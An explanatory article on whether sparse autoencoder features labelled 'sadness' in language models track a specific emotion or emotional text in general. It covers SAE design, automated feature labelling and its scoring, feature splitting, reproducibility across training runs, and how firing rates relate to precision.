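# Whether sparse autoencoder features in language models encode specific emotions or general affective text

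## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what could an "emotion feature" be tracking?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The SAE learns to reconstruct each list from a few active units in a very large set. Researchers call the units features, the set a dictionary, and the number of features the dictionary's width. A person or another language model then reads texts on which a feature is active and gives the feature a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "sadness".

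A feature labeled "sadness" may represent that specific emotion, as the label suggests, but the label could also fit a feature that is active on every unpleasant state, on emotional writing of any kind, or only on a few words common in sad texts. For example, most readers would call the sentence "My husband died in March, and I still lay the table for two" sad, although it names no emotion. A "sadness" feature could be active on this sentence for any of these reasons.

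### From neurons to directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers also move information from one token's stream to another's. By the middle of the network, the vector at the number "two" can therefore contain information about the husband's death.

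Many neurons, the single units inside a model's layers, are poor candidates for representing sadness because they respond to unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound words such as "prime factors" and found some, but on a much wider body of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. They had looked specific only because the first set of texts was narrow, and an emotion feature tested on a narrow set of texts can look specific for the same reason.

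The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops the idea using small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small case, in which two properties share a single number. Suppose the number is +1 when a text concerns bereavement and −1 when it concerns tax law. Reading positive values as bereavement and negative ones as tax law fails only when a text concerns both and the values cancel to zero. If each subject occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. Rare properties can therefore share a number with few errors, but that number then varies with two unrelated subjects.

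Superposition remains a hypothesis about large trained models. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, present it as one possible cause of polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe another, in which two features can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Under either explanation, researchers would look for a direction in the activations, which need not line up with any one neuron.

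### How an SAE splits an activation

SAEs search for such directions without a predefined list of concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

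$$f_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ a learned constant, and $\sigma$ a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of $x$ out of the features that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which stays fixed once training ends, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned constant vector. The activation $f_i(x)$ changes from token to token and sets how much of $d_i$ goes into the reconstruction. At "two" in the widow's sentence, the reconstruction might contain three units of a "sadness" direction, two units of a direction for household meals, and smaller amounts of others. Because $w_i$ and $d_i$ are separate vectors, what makes a feature fire can differ from what it adds to the residual stream. For example, a feature could fire only on sadness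 but push the model's output towards gloom in general.

In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises this loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the length $\|d_i\|_2$ in the penalty, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The loss does not depend on what a direction means. The SAE learns a direction for sadness only if it helps reconstruct the model's activations with a small penalty, and it can learn a direction for "unpleasant" or "first-person narrative" for the same reason.

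Designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. The ReLU function, which Templeton and colleagues used, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest values at each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$ of its own:

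$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \ \text{ if } z > \theta, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design for SAEs to address a weakness of ReLU. When a concept is absent, the encoder's raw value is usually low but can still be slightly positive, and ReLU keeps any positive value. Lowering $b_i$ removes these stray activations but also understates the genuine ones. A threshold determines whether a feature is active without changing the estimate of how strongly it is active. The paper also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features.

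The table shows the outputs of the three functions for the same invented raw values at the token "March" in the widow's sentence. Using the same values makes the functions easier to compare, although separately trained SAEs would produce different ones.

| Invented feature | Raw value | ReLU | TopK, $k=2$ | JumpReLU, $\theta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names of months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
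| death in the family | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| sadness | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| meals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A feature "fires" when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. The sadness feature fires on "March" under ReLU and JumpReLU but not under TopK, because two other features have stronger activations. Some SAEs change rules after training. The variant introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the largest values across a whole batch of samples during training, then applies a fixed threshold once training is finished. Any count of firings therefore depends on the SAE's design. The design does not seem to affect interpretability much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found randomly chosen JumpReLU and TopK features about equally interpretable in manual and automated comparisons.

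The number of features in a dictionary can affect how specific its emotion features are. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the same layer. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven more specific features in the largest. A "sadness" feature could similarly split into features for grief, homesickness and disappointment. A finding that a feature is specific to one emotion therefore applies only to that feature in that dictionary, since another dictionary may divide the same model's activations differently. The dictionaries may also be incomplete. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent could be unexplained.

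Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. So a feature with a convincing description may still be something the language model does not use.

### Five hypotheses about a "sadness" feature

The simplest hypothesis is that the feature detects certain words. It would fire on "died" both in the widow's sentence and in "the battery died". The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues contain such features. One fires on the word "alone", and its examples range from a lyric about lying in tears all night to the line "Home is when I'm alone with you."

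The second hypothesis is that the label is accurate, so the feature tracks sadness however a text conveys it and stays inactive on fear, anger and boredom. A feature labelled "Sadness" in Templeton and colleagues' 1-million-feature dictionary provides some evidence for this. They gave the model an unfinished text in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". The feature was active on "John feels", although the text contains no word for sadness or crying. A feature that only matched a list of words would not explain this result, but one that tracked something wider than sadness would, and Templeton and colleagues' own description of the feature covers sadness, crying, grief and "related emotional distress".

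The third hypothesis is that the feature tracks a family of states. It might track anything unpleasant, or only states that are both unpleasant and low in energy. In either case, loneliness, exhaustion and hopelessness would activate it about as much as grief does.

Fourth, the feature might track affective text in general, meaning text that expresses, describes or implies any emotion or mood. It would then fire on the widow's sentence and on a wedding speech, but not on a recipe. Some features do seem to be this broad. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) switched off emotion-related SAE features and found two groups. Switching off one group affected all six emotions studied strongly and fairly evenly, while switching off the other affected particular emotions much more than the rest.

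The last hypothesis is that the feature tracks style. People often write about sadness in the first person, in a confessional tone and with domestic detail, as in the widow's sentence. A style feature would also fire on a cheerful confession, but would miss a death notice in a newspaper. Many of the published examples for the "Sadness" feature are lines of dialogue, including one about a woman who has just lost her husband, so a link with style is plausible. But another example describes a picture of a face with a drop of water under the eye, which is neither dialogue nor confession and so counts against a purely stylistic account of this feature.

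The widow's sentence would activate a feature of any of the five kinds, so neither it nor more sentences like it can show which kind a feature is. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in code by choosing texts that would distinguish between two explanations of it. They first saw it fire on a misspelled variable name in Python. It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on a misspelling in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector, and it did fire on a division by zero, so it was not limited to spelling mistakes.

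### Strong and weak activations

Several hypotheses about a feature can be true at once, at different strengths of activation. Templeton and colleagues took four features with straightforward meanings and asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well each feature's description matched the text that activated it, using about a thousand activations per feature. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weaker ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. None of the four was an emotion feature, but an emotion feature could easily follow the same pattern. A "sadness" feature might activate strongly only on grief, moderately on loneliness and bad news, and weakly on any sentence containing the word "feel".

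The researchers offer several possible explanations for weak activations, with different implications for an emotion feature. If strength reflects the model's confidence that a concept is present, a sadness feature's weak activations on ambiguous texts still track sadness. If strength reflects how typical an example is, the feature also responds, more weakly, to related states. Weak activations may also come from interference between overlapping directions or a fault in the SAE, in which case they track nothing in particular. Or the label could be slightly wrong, with the error showing up in the weak activations. Templeton and colleagues worry little about weak activations because the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is fair for questions about behaviour, but a study that counts every activation above zero gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones.

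### What a specific feature could be specific to

The second and third hypotheses differ only if sadness is distinct from neighbouring emotions, and psychologists disagree about whether it is. One account treats emotions as discrete categories. Paul Ekman listed six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner distinguished 27 varieties of experience in people's reports of their reactions to 2,185 short videos, with gradual transitions between many of them. Besides sadness, their list includes nostalgia and empathic pain, either of which might also suit the widow's sentence. The other account, which James Russell set out in 1980, places emotional states on two continuous dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but sadness is fairly calm, which puts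 it near loneliness and boredom.

If emotions are real categories, each might have a signature in the brain or body. Several groups report such signatures. They usually record brain activity while people watch films, listen to music or imagine scenes, then train a classifier to predict the intended emotion from the recording. Kragel and LaBar did this with 32 people and seven emotions in their 2015 paper, *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*. On this view, if a classifier works across people and situations, the pattern it relies on is the emotion's signature.

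Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, dispute the inference. They argue that the pattern for "fear" differs from one study to the next, sometimes even when the studies share methods and stimuli. Instances of fear also vary, since a frightened person may run, freeze or attack. They re-analysed brain scans of 16 people who had listened to scenarios of happiness, sadness or fear. A classifier trained with the emotion labels was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They then grouped the scans with a method that does not use labels, after checking that it could find categories planted in artificial data. In this dataset and two others, one of them Cowen and Keltner's, the groupings did not match the emotion labels.

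Neither side's evidence is conclusive. A score of 46 per cent shows that the labels carry some information about brain activity, but it is far too low to establish a signature for each emotion. Groupings made without the labels may reflect whatever varies most in the scans, which need not be emotion. Azari and colleagues concede that small samples, insensitive imaging or several signatures per emotion could explain the inconsistent patterns, and they present their work as a proof of concept rather than a test of a theory.

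General and specific representations may also exist side by side. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Wager and colleagues scanned people during unpleasant sounds, unpleasant images and two kinds of pain. They found a general pattern of negative feeling spread over many brain regions, as well as patterns specific to each type of stimulus, largely in early sensory pathways. Predicting how people felt required both. The study compared types of stimulus rather than emotions such as sadness and fear, so it doesn't settle the dispute about emotion categories, but it does show that finding a general signal doesn't rule out specific ones.

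Language models learn from text, and people write "sad" and "afraid" in different contexts whether or not the two states have separate signatures in the body. A model could acquire separate features from that usage alone, so neither a sadness-specific feature nor a broad one would be evidence about whether Ekman is right. The dispute still matters because it determines what a test has to rule out. A feature that fires on grief but not on joy, for example, may be tracking only valence. To count as specific to sadness, a feature must respond to sadness, or act on it, much more than it does for other emotions of similar valence and arousal. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) avoids the question of single features by combining SAE features into "emotion spaces" that predict human affective perception across languages. Such a space can make good predictions even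 if none of its features is specific to one emotion.

### Measuring the match between feature and emotion

Three measures describe how well a feature's firing matches its target emotion, the one named in its label. The true-positive rate is the share of texts showing the target emotion on which the feature fires. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without that emotion on which it fires, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what those texts are. A "sadness" feature may have a false-positive rate near zero on weather reports and a high one on angry letters. Precision is the share of texts that show the target emotion among all those on which the feature fires, and it depends heavily on how common that emotion is in the collection. All three measures also depend on whether firing is counted by token or by text. If one active token is enough to count a whole text, longer texts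 are more likely to be counted.

Published studies use different names for these measures. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present whenever a feature is active. This is precision as defined above, whereas in medical statistics specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. They call the true-positive rate "sensitivity". Gao and colleagues use precision and recall to judge a feature's description rather than the feature itself. One of their example features fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" has good recall because it covers every firing, but poor precision because it also covers many other uses of the word. Judged as a detector of "stop", the same feature has high precision and a low true-positive rate.

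An emotion label can be too broad in the same way. If a feature fires only on bereavement, every text that activates it will fit the label "sadness", but most sad texts will not activate it. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, because unbiased samples of text about a concept are hard to produce and many features may represent something narrower than their visible examples suggest.

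## How does a feature get an emotion label, and how much does the label show?

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to read through, so language models write most of the labels. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) traces the usual procedure to earlier work in which GPT-4 described single neurons in GPT-2. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model under study, record the feature's activation on every token, and keep the passages with the highest activations. Another language model then labels the feature with a short description of what those passages have in common.

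Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activations on other text. In one version, a model reads the label and a new passage and estimates the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. In a simpler version, called detection scoring, the model only predicts which passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The labels for a dictionary of about 32,000 features scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

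### Why a label can be too narrow or too broad

Suppose a feature has these activations (the numbers are invented):

| Passage | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| a eulogy | 9.1 |
| a letter after a divorce | 8.4 |
| a lonely first week at college | 5.0 |
| an angry complaint | 2.2 |
| a wedding speech | 1.1 |
| a recipe | 0 |

A labelling model given only the strongest examples will label the feature "sadness", even though the feature fires on every emotional passage in the table. Han and colleagues used the top ten passages per feature, and a large collection of text easily contains ten eulogies, which could fill that list.

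A feature's label can describe only a small part of the text that activates it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One feature's label refers to "discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", but the feature is active on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

Scoring only partly detects this kind of error. A feature labeled "sadness" might actually fire on emotional text of every kind. In a detection test, half of its 100 active passages might be sad and the other half angry, frightened or joyful, while the 100 inactive passages, drawn from ordinary web text, are all neutral. A judge who relies on the label would sort 150 of the 200 passages correctly. If the score is the share sorted correctly, the wrong label gets 0.75, slightly better than the average label in Paulo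 and Belrose's dictionary. If the active passages all come from the top of the feature's activation range, and those passages are all sad, the label gets a perfect score.

The opposite mistake, a label that is too broad, is even harder to catch. If a feature fires only on sadness but is labeled "emotional text", all 100 active passages fit the label and none of the neutral ones do, so the label scores 1.0, the same as "sadness" would. Only inactive passages that show other emotions could lower the score, and a random sample of web text may contain few of them.

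### Three public emotion labels

The website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature of many open SAEs. Each page gives one or more automatic labels, the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. A direction promotes a token if adding it raises the token's logit, the model's raw score for that token coming next. The table compares three features, two from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.

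| Feature | Automatic labels | Tokens on which it fires | Among the most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 1, no. 2405 | "words related to emotions"; "references to emotion and emotional experiences" | 0.008% | "emotion", "emotions", "feelings" |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1, no. 15771 | "mentions of emotions related to sadness and demoralization"; "occurrences of the word 'Sad' and related terms that express sorrow or demoralization" | 0.004% | "der", "omas", "Sad" |
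| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12, no. 6354 | "words related to emotional states and descriptors of distress" | 0.420% | "yg", "yr", "leg" |

Feature 15771 has two labels because two models described it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is about emotions, while GPT-4o mini's is about the word "Sad". The promoted tokens on Neuronpedia's page support the second label. "Der" and "omas" would continue "sad" into "sadder" and "sadomasochism", and sadomasochism has little to do with sorrow. The feature probably detects a piece of spelling more than an emotion. If so, it would miss sadness expressed without that spelling, as in a description of a widow who still sets the table for two.

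Feature 2405 has a much broader label, but its trigger may be just as narrow. It promotes words for talking about emotion, which are common in a psychology textbook but absent from the widow's sentence. A label like "words related to emotions" could describe either a feature that fires on emotional writing or one that fires on words used to discuss emotion.

The Llama feature fires about a hundred times as often as the "Sad" feature, but the two rates come from different models and different collections of text. The Llama feature's promoted tokens give no clue to its meaning. Its Neuronpedia label mentions both "emotional states" and "distress", so it is unclear whether joy would activate the feature. All three labels are reasonable starting points, but none is precise enough to choose between the five hypotheses about a "sadness" feature.

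### Rating activations one at a time

A single score for a label hides how the match changes with the strength of activation. The ratings that Templeton and colleagues collected from Claude 3 Opus in May 2024 do show it, because each one applies to a single activation. The scale was:

| Score | Relation between the feature's description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the whole passage |
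| 1 | related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | loosely related to the active text, or related to what surrounds it |
| 3 | a clean match with the active text |

Ratings fell as activations weakened, but some weak activations were still recognisably related to the concept. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. The researchers noted that rounding weak activations down to zero can raise specificity at the low end without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse.

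Four features with straightforward meanings are not a representative sample of a whole dictionary. In a separate comparison, randomly selected features got significantly higher ratings than neurons from the previous layer. That supports using SAEs over neurons, but it is weak evidence of how narrow any one feature is.

For an emotion feature, the useful part of this method is the curve of ratings across activation levels, because a "sadness" feature that also responds weakly to anger would have lower ratings at low activations. Like detection scoring, however, high ratings show only that a description covers what activates the feature, not that a narrower description would fail. If the description were "emotional text", every sad passage would earn a 3, so even a feature specific to sadness would get high ratings.

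### Five coffee features with similar labels

A single dictionary may contain features labelled "sadness", "grief" and "regret", so it also matters whether labels can distinguish between neighbouring features. Ronge and colleagues tested this using five features in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B whose labels all mention coffee but differ in emphasis.

For each of the five features, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label better than the other four labels. The list for "cafés and coffee culture" included "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar", and the list for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew". They recorded how strongly every feature responded to all fifty terms, rescaled the activations so that the features were comparable, and added up each feature's activations for each list. If the labels were accurate, each list should activate its own feature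 most.

The table gives the totals, with short versions of the labels. Bold marks the response of each feature to its own list.

| Feature | Drinks list | Coffee terms list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Cultural significance list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
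| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

Only two of the five lists, those for coffee terms and for cafés, activated their own feature most. Random matching would produce one such match on average. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions cannot be used to tell the features apart. That seems right for the set as a whole, although the café list activated the café feature clearly more than it activated the other features.

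The design may make some labels look worse than they are. Most terms appeared outside a sentence, and the drinks feature depends heavily on context. It fires after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. So its low total on its own list partly reflects the use of isolated words. Its label is still misleading, since poison is neither wine nor coffee. The researchers also chose the terms themselves, and ten per label is a small sample.

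Even features with identical labels can behave differently on the same text. This happens with three features in different layers that are all labeled "references to coffee". The one in layer 29 fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues count an emotion feature, labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", among their successes. It fires strongly on "regret", "grief", "sorrow" and "sadness", and more weakly on words such as "heart" and "aching". The label fits better than those of the coffee features, but nearly all of these words fall within what it describes. A feature for unpleasant emotions in general could respond to them in the same way, so the list is not enough to show whether this one is specific to sadness. They also steered the model with the feature, which checks the label in a different way.

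### Testing a label by writing new text

A language model can write new passages that fit the label, instead of predicting activations on existing ones, and researchers can measure whether the feature fires on them. Han and colleagues built SAGE, a system that does this repeatedly. One model reads the ten strongest passages for a feature and proposes four explanations. It then writes test sentences for each explanation, and the system runs them through the model under study. Depending on the activations, SAGE accepts the explanation, rejects it, rewrites it or tries another sentence. The instructions also require at least one negative control, meaning a guess about what should not activate the feature.

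A feature in the model Qwen3-4B shows the benefit of testing a label on new sentences. Its ordinary label described English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE wrote sentences with "won't" and "don't", but the feature did not fire on either. It turned out to respond to "can't". The test showed that the label was too broad without further reading of the strongest examples. An equivalent test for an "emotional text" feature would use happy, angry, frightened and sad sentences. If the feature fired only on the sad ones, the label would have to be narrowed.

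Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 to write the explanations for both. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known level. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE's explanations reached 59 per cent and Neuronpedia's 30 per cent. The averages on the older correlation score were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.64. So a label that does reasonably well on existing text can still be a poor guide to which new text will activate the feature. With only ten features per layer, the size of the gap is uncertain, but SAGE had the higher generative accuracy at every layer.

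*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to train a model that writes labels. The model receives the feature's direction but not the passages that activate it. It first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. Then it proposes several labels for each new feature, another model writes texts to fit each label, and the researchers measure the highest activation those texts produce. Further training makes the model more likely to write the successful labels and less likely to write plausible but less successful ones. The researchers ran this second stage twice.

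The resulting labels had a generative accuracy of 49 per cent, averaged over two layers in each of three models, meaning that the text produced with this method strongly activated the feature about half the time. Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, reached 27 per cent, and labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 43 per cent. GPT-4o mini also wrote the Llama label in the table of emotion features above, so some caution about that label is reasonable.

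He et al. also measured how often features with dissimilar directions received similar labels, using 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 15.92 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.74 per cent for their own. Vague phrases such as "technical terms related to" a field contributed to this overlap, and "words related to emotions" is similarly vague.

Neither system fully solves the problem of a feature that is labelled "sadness" but really responds to a broader range of emotions. Generative accuracy exposes labels that are too broad, because many of the sentences written from them won't activate the feature, but it doesn't expose labels that are too narrow. If a feature fires on all unpleasant emotions, every sad sentence will activate it, and the label "sadness" will get a perfect score. SAEExplainer's training could even favour such labels, since it rewards the highest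 activation. If bereavement activates a broad feature more than anything else does, "bereavement" will score higher than the more accurate "unpleasant emotions". SAGE's negative controls can reveal this mistake, but only if the model happens to write controls that express neighbouring emotions.

### Feature splitting

The breadth of a label also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries replaced a "San Francisco" feature with narrower features that had similar directions, which they call feature splitting. Larger dictionaries can also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. The study's two larger dictionaries, for example, had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

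How often a concept occurs in the training text largely determines whether it gets a feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues found this pattern for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, which are features that fire at least once in a large sample. In their widest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million features were live.

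If the rule also holds for emotions, common states such as sadness should get their own features in fairly small dictionaries, while homesickness would need a larger one. GPT-2 small's dictionary on Neuronpedia has 24,576 features, so under the rule it should have features for concepts that occur at least once in about 25,000 tokens. The "Sad" feature fires at almost exactly that rate. This extrapolates from a very different model, but it suggests that the lack of a "homesickness" feature in a small dictionary is little evidence about whether the language model represents homesickness, since the model can still do so through a combination of other features.

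Splitting can also be uneven. Paulo and Belrose describe a problem from earlier research, known as feature absorption, in which a general feature for words starting with L stays inactive on "lion" because a specific "lion" feature is active instead. The same could happen with emotions. A feature for unpleasant states might be inactive on fear and anger because separate features cover them. It would then look like a sadness feature, but only because of how this particular SAE divided emotions among its features.

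The five coffee features may be another case of splitting, as Ronge and colleagues suggest. They expected split features to overlap, but also expected each to respond to some words that the others did not. They did not find that pattern. The SAE may have divided the concept of coffee in a way that no short label captures, or the labels may have been wrong.

### Does the feature come back when the SAE is retrained?

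An SAE starts training from random values, set by a number called the seed. If a "sadness" feature reflects something in the language model, it should appear again when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. To check, researchers compare feature directions from the two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two with about 131,000 each for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Wider SAEs overlapped less, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU SAEs. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent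 of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Features without a partner in the other SAE generally had lower-scoring labels, but a high score doesn't guarantee a partner. One feature that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a label that scored 0.865, but its similarity to its match in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more encouraging result. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, dictionary widths and parts of the network, and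 Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

They also found that unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while the labels of stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether a feature was stable, using only its label. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. An emotion feature that responds to meaning is therefore more likely to be stable than one that responds to a fragment such as "Sad".

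The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activations each time, so the features were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that each SAE often divides a shared region in its own way. If part of the region for unpleasant emotions behaved like this, one run might produce "sadness" and "dread" where another produced "grief" and "distress". Both SAEs would capture the same information, but their categories would come from how each SAE was trained rather than from the language model.

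The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different amounts of data and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With one design, BatchTopK, only 2 per cent of features closely matched a feature in the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was close to that of the larger run long before 50 million tokens, and label scores did not rise consistently with more data. A researcher therefore could not have told from either measure that most of the individual features were still different.

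A loose match between two features can also be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues paired a feature labelled as medical words, particularly about cancer, with one in the larger run labelled as mathematical expressions and code. Each was the other's closest match, but their directions were only moderately similar. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever a study draws conclusions from individual features. For a "sadness" feature, that means retraining the SAE with new seeds, finding the closest direction in each new dictionary, and testing whether it responds to the same emotions, because a matching label alone would not show that it does.

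## What does a high firing rate show?

If a feature labelled "sadness" fires on 90 per cent of the sad texts in a test, this true-positive rate shows that the feature covers sadness well. It doesn't show that the feature is specific to sadness, because a feature that fires on any emotional text would also fire on nearly all the sad texts. Distinguishing a sadness feature from a general one requires testing on texts without sadness, and texts that show other emotions work best.

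### Two invented features

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 texts, 100 are sad, 500 show some other emotion and 400 are neutral. The table shows how many of these texts each of two invented features fires on.

| Texts | Number | Feature A fires on | Feature B fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| sad | 100 | 90 (90%) | 40 (40%) |
| otherwise emotional | 500 | 425 (85%) | 10 (2%) |
| neutral | 400 | 20 (5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
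| all | 1,000 | 535 | 52 |

A fires on more of the sad texts than B does, 90 compared with 40, but its precision for sadness is much lower. Only 17 per cent of the 535 texts on which A fires are sad, compared with 77 per cent of the 52 on which B fires. The label "affective text" would suit A much better, because 515 of its 535 texts show some emotion, a precision of 96 per cent. B has the same precision for affective text, but that label would be far too broad for it, because it fires on only 50 of the 600 emotional texts.

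Bayes' rule connects the true-positive rate with precision:

$$P(\text{sad} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{sad})\,P(\text{sad})}{P(\text{fires})}$$

For A this gives 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.535, or a 17 per cent chance that a text is sad when A fires. The 90 per cent is the chance that A fires when a text is sad, and it is a mistake to confuse the two.

A second form of the rule compares sadness with the other emotions directly:

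$$\frac{P(\text{sad} \mid \text{fires})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{fires})} = \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{sad})}{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{sad})}{P(\text{other})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a firing should change the odds. It is 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 for A and 0.40/0.02 = 20 for B. The odds that an emotional text in this collection is sad start at 1 to 5. They barely change if A fires, to 1 to 4.7, but rise to 4 to 1 if B fires. When sad texts are compared with neutral ones, however, A's likelihood ratio is 18, so a study that made only this comparison would probably call A a good sadness feature.

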